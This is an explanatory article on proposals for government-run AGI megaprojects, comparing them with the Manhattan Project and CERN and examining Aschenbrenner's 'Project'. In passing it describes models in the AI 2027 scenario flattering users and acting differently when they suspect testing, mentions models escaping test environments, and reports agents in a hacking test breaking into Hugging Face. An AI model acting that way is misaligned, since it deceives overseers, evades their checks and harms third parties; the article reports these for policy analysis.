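# National and international AGI megaprojects as a route to safe superintelligence

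## The claim that one public project would make superintelligence safe

An AGI megaproject is a proposed public project, run by one or more governments, that would concentrate development of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) in a single organisation. Its advocates usually model it on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb, or CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states own and run together. Many of them argue that competing companies would build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, too quickly and with too little care, and that one accountable organisation could build it more safely.

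Private companies have led AI so far. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a paper on how the United States might run such a project, contrasts this with nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications, where states played a much larger part. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a state programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, but the purpose it gave was "racing to and acquiring" the technology, not safety. People easily confuse the two aims because an organisation serving either might look much the same from outside.

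### AGI, superintelligence and alignment

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do, at least as well and as cheaply, though definitions vary. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the research organisation Forethought defines it as a system that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, requires only human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. A system could meet the looser definition well before the stricter one, so two governments that both promised to act "at AGI" might have promised different things.

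Frontier development is the training of the most capable models of the day. Developers train a model by running data through it on very large numbers of specialised chips and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. The weights are the finished product, so anyone who copies them has the model.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly every task. Some researchers expect it soon after AGI, because AI systems that can do AI research would help build their own successors, a feedback loop known as an intelligence explosion. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in 2025, puts nine months between the first AI that codes better than any human engineer and superintelligence. Kokotajlo and his colleagues stress how uncertain that interval is. Another researcher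 has come to think, since writing the Forethought note, that an explosion driven by software alone may be fairly muted.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or overseers intend, including when they cannot check its work. Nobody yet knows how to do this for systems more capable than their overseers. Part of the difficulty comes from training, in which developers score a model's behaviour and adjust its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The score tracks what developers want when the model writes code that either runs or fails, but when it gives advice on a question they cannot answer themselves, they can only reward what looks right to them. The fictional model in *AI 2027* learns to be honest about machine-learning experiments, where researchers can verify the answers, but keeps telling users what they want to hear about politics. *AI 2027*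 explains that outside the checkable cases, training "can't tell the honest claims from claims merely appearing to be honest".

Testing has the same problem. Researchers in the scenario make a model appear to be unobserved to see whether it misbehaves, but the models eventually become clever enough to suspect a trap. The scenario is fiction, and it acknowledges that experts disagree about what goals such systems would acquire. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who favours a "CERN for AI", says in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that people disagree about how hard alignment will be and how much AI will help to solve it, but that everyone agrees the work is unfinished.

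### The chain from one project to safety

The safety claim depends on three steps. Governments concentrate frontier development in one organisation, the organisation gains some advantage that competing companies lack, and it uses that advantage to solve alignment before it builds superintelligence. Each step can fail separately. A government might merge its companies but gain no lead over a foreign rival. The project might gain a year's lead and use it to develop weapons. Or it might spend the year on alignment, with the best people available, and still not find a solution.

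How much a megaproject would improve safety depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. If commercial incentives are enough to solve it, because customers will not buy AI they cannot trust, a megaproject adds little. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a second edition of the same note, gives this possibility as one reason for increased hesitancy about the idea. If alignment needs decades, a lead of a few months will not help much either. The case for a project is strongest if alignment needs months or a few years of careful work that competing companies would skip.

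Advocates claim five advantages, and the most familiar is that it would reduce racing, in which developers work faster and with less care for fear that a rival will get there first. A company that holds a model back for six months of testing may lose customers and staff to one that does not, so even a cautious company has reason to hurry. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* proposes that the government bring together the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have them disclose their plans in confidence, and get them to agree on shared safety protocols. Removing domestic competitors would still leave foreign ones, though. The programme that the Commission urged in 2024 would have ended the race between American companies in order to compete with China.

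A lead is the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, argues in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that Western developers may want to "spend some of our lead" on safety and would have to coordinate to do it. He imagines officials deciding whether to delay the next training run by three months because their alignment measurements have become ambiguous. A project that is a year ahead could accept the delay, but one that is only two months ahead probably could not. Brundage adds that a very large lead gives small rivals no reason to cut corners, since they could not catch up even if they ignored safety altogether. Even then, the leader has to choose to slow down for its lead to improve safety.

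Slowing down requires a person or body with recognised authority to halt training or deployment and enforce the halt. When companies compete, each chief executive can halt only their own. The design in Forethought's 2026 note, called "Intelsat for AGI" after an international satellite consortium, would put kill switches in the project's datacentres and give the leadership of every founding state access to them. The author wants the switches mainly to deter the United States from seizing the datacentres, rather than to guard against a misaligned model, but they could also end a training run that had gone wrong.

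Of the advantages claimed for a public project, better protection of model weights is the one advocates most often say only a state can provide. A RAND Corporation report cited in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing weights. A theft would also erase much of the leading developer's advantage, since the thief would start from a copy of its model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives a more general argument for consolidation, which is that if every additional frontier developer brings a large fixed risk of accident or theft, then fewer developers means less risk. The argument depends on whether each developer does add such a risk. One enormous project may also attract more determined thieves than several smaller ones.

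The remaining advantage is pooled money, computing power and researchers. Brundage points out that the best safety engineer and the best security engineer each help only one organisation today, which may not be the one with the most capable model. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, the White House draws up a plan to take the datacentres of trailing American companies and give them to the leader, which would raise that company's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%, against 10% for its Chinese rival. More computing power would speed up capabilities research as readily as safety research, so the gain for safety depends on how the project divides it.

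Most of these advantages give a project more time or help it use that time. Pooling resources gains time, guarding the weights keeps it from being lost, and the project can use it if there is less racing and someone can call a halt. The researchers would still need to work out what to do with the time.

Critics' main concern is that a single project would concentrate power, putting the most capable AI under the control of a group small enough to escape outside checks. It would leave no rival company with both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. For that reason, Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) guesses that centralisation would do more harm than good, while calling the overall balance very unclear. Aschenbrenner considers private superintelligence the greater danger, because a chief executive who controlled it might be able to overthrow the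 government, whereas courts, a constitution and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained armed governments for centuries. Brundage hopes to keep the capabilities in one place while spreading decisions about them among many governments and members of the public. The disagreement is largely about whether such checks would survive once the project became more powerful than the institutions checking it.

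### Three designs under the same names

The labels "Manhattan Project for AI" and "CERN for AI" could each describe several kinds of institution. Brundage lists about eight questions that "CERN for AI" leaves open, including which countries take part and whether private development continues alongside the project. He doubts whether he should keep using the label. Three designs matter for the safety claim.

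A national project is one government-run or government-directed programme that carries out most or all of a country's frontier AI development. Its researchers need not be civil servants. Aschenbrenner expects the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily and to deal with the Defense Department much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. A national project can end the race between a country's own companies, and it leaves one government in control of the result.

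A more modest option is a joint research laboratory without a monopoly, which several states, perhaps with private partners, would fund while companies carry on building frontier models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) describes an "AI Safety Project" with its own computing power and engineers, and with access to leading models through agreements with their developers. It would pool researchers, but it would gain no lead over anyone and could not order a company to stop, so it would concentrate little power. The 2024 paper on computing power calls a laboratory with this purpose a "CERN for AI Safety", and distinguishes it from a "CERN for Frontier AI" that would train the most capable models itself.

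*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes giving one joint international laboratory a monopoly on training models above a set amount of computing power, with member states outlawing such training elsewhere. In theory this design offers all five advantages. But it needs a worldwide ban that holds, and the paper explicitly sets aside whether governments could be persuaded to agree to one.

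Evidence about one project design often can't be applied to another. CERN's record is good evidence that states can share an expensive laboratory and its results, but they did not have to close their own laboratories to do it, so its record has little bearing on a monopoly. The fear of dictatorship is a serious objection to a national project but hardly applies to an institute that only does safety research. Advocates who cite both CERN's reputation for openness and the Manhattan Project's speed are drawing on two institutions that worked in very different ways.

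### Whether alignment is described or assumed

For each case, then, the question is whether its author explains how researchers would make a superintelligent system reliable and how anyone would know they had succeeded, or explains only who would be in charge by then.

Brundage wrote a short and a long version of his plan. In the short version, one step is to scale AI far beyond human intelligence "while preserving alignment with human values". This assumes that alignment can be preserved, without explaining how. In the long version, companies would probe one another's models for faults, AI systems would do safety research under human supervision, and outside scientists would study the inner workings of the most capable models under secure conditions. The participants would also agree in advance on milestones and on how much risk to accept. This is a research programme, and nothing in it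 guarantees success before someone builds superintelligence. But unlike the short version, it is specific enough for an expert to object to particular items.

A proposal that fails this test may still be good policy, since someone who designs a voting system can reasonably leave the science to scientists. But taken alone, it supports a claim about who should govern superintelligence, not a claim that superintelligence would be safe. Passing the test is also only limited evidence of safety. *AI 2027* is a story with two endings, "race" and "slowdown", and its technical account of alignment shows what informed people think might work without showing that it does.

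Two historical projects and five scenarios and proposals bear directly on the claim. One of the five, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is a useful comparison because it seeks the same gain in time through a treaty between the United States and China, without merging the companies into one.

| Case | Date | Who controls the work | Monopoly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–46 | US government, through the Army | Yes, within the United States |
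| "The Project" (Aschenbrenner) | 2024 | US government, working through merged companies | Yes, among Western developers |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | 2025 | One company, with government oversight | Mostly, within the United States; a Chinese project continues |
| CERN | Since 1954 | Member states, through a council | No |
| MAGIC | 2023 | States that sign the treaty | Yes, worldwide, above a computing threshold |
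| Intelsat for AGI | 2026 | US-led consortium; the United States holds 52% of votes | Yes, for members |
| *AI 2040* | 2026 | Companies, under a US–China treaty | No |

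## The Manhattan Project: how it handled danger, secrecy and the decision to continue

The Manhattan Project is the one case in which a government put all the work on a dangerous technology under a single management and completed it. The US Army ran the project from 1942 under General Leslie Groves, an engineer, though most of its workers were employed by universities and companies under contract. Robert Oppenheimer directed the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, where physicists designed the bombs. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, contractors separated uranium-235, the scarce form of uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The chemical company DuPont built reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, to make plutonium, which could also fuel a bomb.

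The project cost about $2 billion at the time. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* puts that at around $30 billion after inflation, compared with the $100 billion to $500 billion that investors have promised for Stargate, a private programme of AI datacentres. The workforce passed 100,000 in 1944. The National Park Service's *Hanford* counts more than 45,000 people at the Hanford site at its peak, many of whom did not know what the work was for.

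### The atmosphere calculation

A fission bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms, but its heat can in principle make light atoms fuse, which releases more energy. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether one explosion might start a self-sustaining fusion reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) describes the fear as one about hydrogen in the air and water, but the calculation that settled the matter dealt mainly with nitrogen, which makes up most of the air.

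Hans Bethe, later head of theoretical physics at Los Alamos, immediately dismissed the idea that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who led the project's Chicago laboratory, took it seriously. By the writer Pearl Buck's account, he told Oppenheimer that all work on the bomb should stop if there were even the slightest chance of this happening. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* repeats his reported remark that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than take that risk. Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, a physicist skilled at calculation.

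For the fire to spread, each newly heated patch of air has to gain energy from fusion faster than it loses it. It loses energy mainly as radiation, which hot electrons give off and which escapes because air is transparent to it. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin compared the gains and losses in a report for Los Alamos. Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three chose the more dangerous assumption wherever they were unsure. In one version of the calculation, they assumed that the nuclei react every time they collide. Even then, they found that "the energy losses to radiation always overcompensate the gains due to the reactions" (quoted in Inside Science).

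The margin of safety narrowed as the air got hotter. Just beyond 10 million electronvolts, which is more than 100 billion degrees, the ratio of energy losses to energy gains fell to about 1.6. But heating enough air to that temperature would, according to a separate calculation, take the complete fission of more than a million kilograms of material, and the bombs of 1945 held less than a hundred kilograms each. In a bigger fireball, the hot electrons would also pass their energy to the light streaming past them, which would quench the reaction. The three physicists still asked for further work, because the argument was complicated and lacked a good experimental basis. They also warned that a reaction that died out after a few hundred metres might still cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination.

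Los Alamos report LA-602 dates from April 1946, according to the Institute of Physics, Polish Academy of Sciences. Hackaday wrongly places it about six months before Trinity, the first test explosion, in July 1945. The people who went ahead with Trinity therefore relied on earlier wartime calculations, which Bethe remembered as decisive. In a 1991 interview, quoted by the user undefined314 on an online physics forum, he said Konopinski had shown ignition of the atmosphere to be "incredibly impossible".

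The project probably handled safety best when it checked whether its work could end the world. Teller raised the danger, a senior colleague thought a real chance of it would be reason enough to stop, and capable people did the calculations using cautious assumptions. But the check took place entirely inside the project. Teller also helped to dismiss the danger, outside physicists could not review his reasoning, and no separate body had the job of giving or refusing permission.

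### Hanford's spare tubes

Hanford's B Reactor was a block of graphite with aluminium tubes running through it. Workers filled the tubes with uranium slugs and pumped river water through to cool them. Voices of the Manhattan Project's *B Reactor* gives its planned output as more than a million times that of the first experimental reactor in Chicago. The only pilot plant, at Oak Ridge, was cooled by air, and there was no time to build another. DuPont was therefore scaling up a design that nobody had tried at near full size.

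The physicists specified 1,500 tubes for the reactor. George Graves, a DuPont engineer, insisted on room for error. The company built the reactor with 2,004 tubes, according to the Energy Department's history, published by OSTI. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, some of the scientists objected that DuPont was being too cautious.

Crews loaded the first fuel on 13 September 1944, according to the Hanford Site's *B Reactor*. The reactor started, lost power over several hours and shut down, then restarted on its own and faded again. The cause, which nobody had foreseen, was xenon-135, a gas that forms when uranium splits and that absorbs neutrons, the particles that carry the chain reaction from one atom to the next. Xenon built up until the reaction stopped, then decayed until the reaction could begin again. The official Hanford page *Projects & Facilities* explains that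 crews filled the other 504 tubes, and the extra uranium supplied enough neutrons to overcome the xenon. By November the reactor was running smoothly. Crawford Greenewalt, DuPont's link with the physicists, says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Control Room* that the spare capacity "saved us".

DuPont's engineers had not predicted xenon poisoning, but they generally distrusted any design that works only if every assumption behind it is correct, and they had enough standing in the project to act on that distrust despite the physicists' complaints. Bankoff, one of the participants, protests in a letter, *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* (2004), that histories of the reactor have largely skipped over these engineers. A single AI project would need people like Graves, with the budget to add precautions that its best researchers thought unnecessary.

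The comparison slightly overstates the value of the spare tubes as a safety precaution, though. They rescued the production schedule, but the fault itself made the reactor shut down, which is the safest thing a reactor can do. Operators could also see that there was a fault because the power fell, whereas a model that behaved well only during tests would give its developers no such sign.

### What the workers at Oak Ridge did not know

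The Army compartmentalised the project, telling people only what it thought their own task required. Richard Feynman, who was a junior physicist at Los Alamos, recalls in *Los Alamos From Below* how this policy nearly led to a disaster at Oak Ridge.

Staff at Oak Ridge kept getting their measurements of uranium-235 wrong, and the physicist Emilio Segrè said he would have to go there to find out why. The Army refused at first because its policy was to keep all of Los Alamos's information in one place. When Segrè finally went, he saw workers wheeling a large bottle of uranium in solution and asked whether they meant to handle the purified material the same way. They said they did. When he asked whether it would explode, nobody knew what he was talking about.

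Army officers knew how much uranium-235 a bomb needs, and that the plant would never hold that much in one place. They did not know that water slows neutrons, and that slow neutrons are far better at splitting uranium-235. Uranium dissolved in water therefore needs only a small fraction of the bomb quantity to start a chain reaction. Such a reaction could have killed people nearby with a burst of radiation, though it would not have flattened the plant as a bomb would. According to Feynman, the Army's first response was that the workers were now upset, and that this proved it should never have let any information through.

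Oppenheimer told Segrè to survey the Oak Ridge plant while two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much material could safely be stored together. Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge and found the danger was greater than Segrè had reported, because Segrè had noticed large stacks of boxes in one room but missed another stack on the far side of the same wall. The engineers could easily reduce the danger by adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and spacing the boxes further apart. But a colonel wanted Feynman to give the engineers the safety rules without explaining the physics. On Oppenheimer's instructions, Feynman answered that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety on those terms. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed to let him explain it.

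Oak Ridge then set up its own groups to do the calculations, and its engineers redesigned the plant so that no single stuck valve could let uranium accumulate. When they showed Feynman the new blueprints, he pointed at a symbol he did not recognise and asked what would happen if that valve got stuck. They traced the pipes and found that he had happened to point to a flaw.

Feynman told this story decades later, for laughs, and his numbers are loose. He first says that a tenth of the material would be enough, then corrects himself to a hundredth. But the physics is sound, and so is his explanation of why rules alone would have failed. People who had memorised a list of safe distances between boxes would have had no reason to worry about boxes on the other side of a wall.

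His other example is weaker evidence than he makes it sound. The young soldiers who ran the calculating machines at Los Alamos finished three problems in nine months before anyone told them what the numbers meant. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain, they finished nine in three months. But Feynman had also just replaced a supervisor who had lost interest in supervising, and the team had begun running several problems through the machines at once. The gain probably came partly from openness and partly from better management.

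An AI project would be tempted to compartmentalise for the same reasons, and the hazard would be similar. Testers who aren't allowed to know how colleagues trained a model can't tell which bad behaviour the training would have rewarded, so they don't know where to look for it.

### The deaths at Los Alamos

The two best-known accidents at Los Alamos killed men who understood the danger. On 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian was stacking neutron-reflecting metal bricks around a plutonium core to see how close he could bring it to criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself. He dropped a brick onto the core and died of radiation exposure 25 days later. On 21 May 1946, Louis Slotin was lowering a beryllium half-shell over the same core, with only a screwdriver blade holding the gap open. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later. Los Alamos then stopped doing such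 experiments by hand and used remote control instead.

In both Daghlian's and Slotin's experiments a single slip could kill, a risk DuPont had refused to allow at Hanford. Daghlian died after Japan had announced its surrender, and Slotin died months into peacetime, so wartime haste does not explain the risk. The laboratory changed the procedure only after both deaths, though its physicists already understood the danger.

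The project's official safety record is still good. The Atomic Heritage Foundation reports 62 deaths and 3,879 disabling injuries between January 1943 and June 1945, a rate about 62% below that of private industry, and the National Safety Council gave the project an award for it. But the count stops two months before Daghlian's accident, and it mostly reflects how well contractors ran large building sites and factories, where the dangers were already well known. Hanford and Oak Ridge handled those dangers well, but that skill would be of little use to an AI project.

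### Spies

Advocates of a public project say that only a state can protect model weights from another state. The Army guarded the Manhattan Project with fences and censors, but the Soviet Union still got the bomb's design. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, and Theodore Hall, an American who came to Los Alamos at 18, each passed secrets to Soviet intelligence. *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* counts at least three successful Soviet spies in the laboratory and notes that the Soviet Union exploded its own bomb four years after the war. It concludes that an AI project that protected its secrets only this well would fail.

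Security at Los Alamos was uneven. Feynman describes censors who queried his wife's shopping list because it looked like a code, and who sent back a letter because it contained the decimal digits of 1 divided by 273. Yet early on, the laboratory kept its reports on the bomb in wooden cabinets with ordinary padlocks, and anyone could tip a cabinet backwards and pull the papers out from underneath. Workmen who disliked walking round to the gate had cut a hole in the fence. After the war, Feynman opened nine cabinets holding copies of every document in the Los Alamos library, because their owner had set all the combinations to the first digits of the mathematical constant *e*. When Feynman's wife was dying in Albuquerque, he reached her by borrowing the car that Fuchs used to carry secrets to Santa Fe.

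None of the precautions addressed the spies who did the damage, because they had clearance and needed the information for their work. The Army could keep Oak Ridge's workers ignorant of the project's purpose, but the designers at Los Alamos had to talk to each other to design the bomb. The secrecy did work against Germany, the enemy the project was set up to beat, and the news of Hiroshima astonished the German physicists held by the British.

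Stolen weights would also be more useful to a thief than stolen bomb designs. Even with Fuchs's reports, Soviet scientists needed years to build reactors and produce plutonium, whereas a government that copied a model's weights would need only enough chips to run it.

### The decision to continue

The fear that Hitler would get a bomb first was the project's original justification and the reason Feynman joined. He refused when a colleague first asked him, went back to his thesis for about three minutes, and then began pacing and thinking about the Germans.

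There was no close race for the bomb. German officials considered a crash programme during the war but decided against it, and neither Japan nor the Soviet Union had a serious one. By late 1944 Allied investigators had captured papers in Strasbourg showing how little Germany had done. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist with the British team, left Los Alamos when he learned this, and agreed to keep his reasons secret. Common Dreams describes him as the only scientist to resign on ethical grounds. Work continued at full speed after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

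In June a committee of Chicago scientists under James Franck sent Washington a report urging the United States to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan. Officials asked four senior physicists, including Oppenheimer and Compton, for advice. The four replied that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

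The relevant question for the safety claim is how the government came to continue the project. Whether officials were right to do so is a separate argument, because Japan was still fighting and they expected an invasion to kill many people. A president could have ended the project with an order, but no one had set a date or an event at which the government would ask again whether the original reason still held. By the time the German danger had gone, there were other reasons to finish. The United States was also four years ahead of anyone else, a far longer lead than the one Aschenbrenner hopes to use for safety, but it did not use that lead to slow down.

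*Are you really in a race?*, an essay that draws on Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, takes three lessons for AGI from these events: experts should find out whether the race is real, be careful when people emphasise secrecy, and not give up their power too easily. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, from late 2026, also concludes that scientists have considerable influence and agency. The record is more mixed. Teller's question about the atmosphere got a serious answer, perhaps because the physicists could settle it among themselves, but Franck's was about policy, which the physicists no longer controlled by then.

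### The argument over the analogy in 2026

An AGI project would be harder to stop than the Manhattan Project would have been. In *Against historic normalization* (October 2026), the historian Adam Tooze argues that AI is not a rerun of the bomb because its political economy is so different. He passes on a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. The Army was spending public money on a project with no customers. Investors have put enormous sums into AI, so a government that halted it would have to answer to them and to everyone with savings in the shares. Nationalising the companies might only shift that pressure to the Treasury.

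Other critics focus on who was in charge. An article in the Indian newspaper Mint calls the two undertakings polar opposites, because the American government started and oversaw the bomb project and "understood the exact nature of the science and technology" involved. The South China Morning Post and CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI?* make similar points about the Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's programme to join government laboratories with technology companies. In the 1940s the state owned the bomb and employed the contractors. CAFE adds that Congress had declared the war.

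This is a strong objection to the label but a weaker one to the proposal, because advocates of a national project want to bring AI under government control. It also overstates what the wartime government knew. The Army did not understand slow neutrons at Oak Ridge, and nobody understood xenon's effect on the reactor until the reactor stopped. The government did have employees and contractors who could work out what was happening within days, whereas a government that took over the AI companies would acquire experts who have not yet solved alignment.

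In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the nuclear policy scholar Rebecca Gibbons (2026) observes that the nuclear analogy for AI seems to have prevailed over at least fifty others, and that the US energy secretary has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". She believes such talk is steering policy off course, but she finds the comparison useful on the concentration of power. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can release a model alone, although the harm from a model would come later and through other people's use of it. Polling suggests that most Americans dislike the president's sole authority, and members of Congress have introduced bills to limit it. A national project would not solve the problem, because it would move the decision from several chief executives to a government that already lets one person decide about nuclear war.

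The most practical objection is that inspectors can track uranium and plutonium far better than the components of an AI system, which people can copy, transfer and adapt. A September essay in *Foreign Affairs*, summarised in Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, made this argument and added that AI has had no disaster like Hiroshima to convince voters that the risk is real. It argued that the recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments are unlikely to sustain the political pressure an oversight regime needs, because they have not done large-scale damage. In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) conclude that governments should learn to govern AI at home before they aim for international frameworks.

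Defenders of the analogy can accept much of this. *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, focuses on how the original project unified a scattered effort, which is a fair description of what Groves did. In a comment on *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, an essay that argues against the prospect, one reader replied that AI resembles the bomb more than electricity or the internet because it has a choke point. The reader argued that if stealing one file gives a rival the whole capability, national security officials will get involved whatever anyone prefers. In *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology*, Maness (2026), a former nuclear planner, concedes that AI has no equivalent of plutonium but thinks the habits of nuclear command and control carry over, above all keeping a human accountable. *The Nuclear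 Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons from the nuclear field and found that the analogy can inform policy even though the technologies differ greatly.

*We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (Scott, December 2026) called for a response to the dangers of AI on the scale of the Manhattan Project. That project showed that a government can assemble money and talent very quickly when it has decided that a problem is urgent, and nothing in its history implies that the problem has to be a weapon.

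Speed and talent were enough in the 1940s partly because of the kind of problem the physicists faced. Konopinski and Teller could list everything that would heat or cool the air, and where they lacked a measurement they could use the worst value that physics allowed. Alignment researchers cannot list all the goals a model might have learned or set a worst-case value for them. A model might also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested, as the fictional models in *AI 2027* eventually do, a problem that physicists measuring nitrogen did not face.

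## Aschenbrenner's "Project" and the safeguards such a project would need

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays on AGI, on 4 June 2024. OpenAI had fired him that April. By his account, repeated in The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he had asked outside experts to comment on a document about safety, and OpenAI treated this as a leak. When he published the essays, he also launched a fund to invest in AGI, so he had a financial interest in the subject. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on setting up and securing a national project, people in Silicon Valley had talked about the idea for years before his essays brought it into the mainstream.

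### When and why the government steps in

Aschenbrenner expects Washington to wake up to AGI as it did to Covid-19. In early March 2020, he recalls, the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down, and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. *Situational Awareness* predicts that officials will similarly underrate AI until something frightens them, perhaps a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon, a model that hacks critical systems by itself, or the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated the leading laboratories. Aschenbrenner expects people in the Pentagon and Congress to start asking around 2026 or 2027 whether America needs a Manhattan Project for AGI, and he expects the country to have one by some point between late 2026 and 2028.

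Aschenbrenner expects the Project to start clumsily, as the American atomic bomb effort did in 1939. After Einstein wrote to the President that year, an official committee looked into uranium, but the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his research and waited months for it. The full-scale effort to build a bomb began in December 1941.

A frightened government could regulate the companies instead of absorbing them. Aschenbrenner thinks regulation might work if AI develops slowly, but he compares managing an intelligence explosion to fighting a war, with the situation changing every week and no time to take standards through a bureaucracy. He also thinks security alone would make a government project necessary, because keeping model weights from Chinese intelligence would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring, less freedom for researchers to leave, and physical protection for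 the datacentres.

Aschenbrenner imagines a joint venture, set up by contract, between the AI laboratories, the big cloud providers and the government. He suggests that the laboratories' participation would be only nominally voluntary, like the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Aschenbrenner points out that private companies would have an unusually large role for a weapon of mass destruction, since companies make components for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one. After the most dangerous period, the companies would develop civilian uses, as Boeing went from building bombers to building the 707 airliner.

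Under Aschenbrenner's plan, Britain, Japan, South Korea and other democracies would join a closer alliance to build superintelligence. His model is the Quebec Agreement, a secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their nuclear resources and promised not to use the bomb without each other's consent. Other countries, including dictatorships, would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that the alliance would not attack them with superintelligence. In return they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules, which the United States would enforce if it had to.

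### What he predicts and what he recommends

Aschenbrenner writes that his "main claim is not normative, but descriptive". He predicts that the government will take charge whether or not anyone likes it, and says the open questions are when and how competently. But he also calls the Project "the only sane" option, and Philipp Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, reads the essay as a call for "the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history". Dubach is right that the essay is advocacy, but "nationalisation" is too strong, because Aschenbrenner says he expects something closer to defence contracting.

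Aschenbrenner's recommendations are more specific than his prediction, and someone who doubts that the Project is inevitable could still agree with all of them. He wants the government to start early, since it would need a couple of years to secure the laboratories and build a working merged organisation. He would have the Senate confirm the Project's key officials, so that Congress would not find out only afterwards, as it did with the Manhattan Project. He also wants the companies to tighten their security at once and build their largest datacentres in the United States.

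Several of Aschenbrenner's dated forecasts had come true by October 2026. He expected AI to beat people with PhDs at raw problem-solving by about 2025 or 2026. OpenAI's o3, announced in December 2024, already outperformed PhD-level experts on advanced science questions, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. He expected AI to bring big technology companies more than $100 billion a year by the same date, and the chipmaker Nvidia took in $89 billion from datacentres in one quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (August 2026). His forecast that AI agents would widely automate software engineering by 2027 or 2028 also looked likely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's newly merged code, though this is the company's own figure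 and people still directed much of the work.

Something like the frightening demonstration also happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (August 2026) describes the scale of the attack.

Aschenbrenner's political forecast had not come true by October 2026, when the leading American laboratories were still separate companies, although his window for the Project runs to 2028. His prediction in *Situational Awareness* that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible" wasn't due yet either. In *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024), Trent Kannegieter argues that this prediction depends on assumptions that need more scrutiny. Kannegieter reports that Aschenbrenner defines AGI as technology that can automate complex knowledge work at or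 above human level, a definition that doesn't require it to be as cheap as a person. So Aschenbrenner has forecast the technology better than the government's response, and the safety argument depends on both forecasts.

### How a lead is supposed to pay for safety

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of the series, Aschenbrenner supposes that developers may need to delay by six months during an intelligence explosion to be more certain that their systems are safe. A project with a two-year lead could do so and still be 18 months ahead, but he thinks one with a two-month lead would almost certainly race on. The project could also use its lead without stopping, by moving a large share of its computing power from capabilities research to alignment.

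Aschenbrenner considers a lead in AI so important because he expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the advantage from a lead of one to three years to that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died.

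If a few months might decide who dominates the world, a lead is valuable, but the officials in charge would be under pressure not to use six months of it for better measurements. A rival that expected to lose everything would also have reason to attack first. Aschenbrenner acknowledges in a footnote that countries would have a big incentive to disable each other's datacentres before one of them gained a permanent lead.

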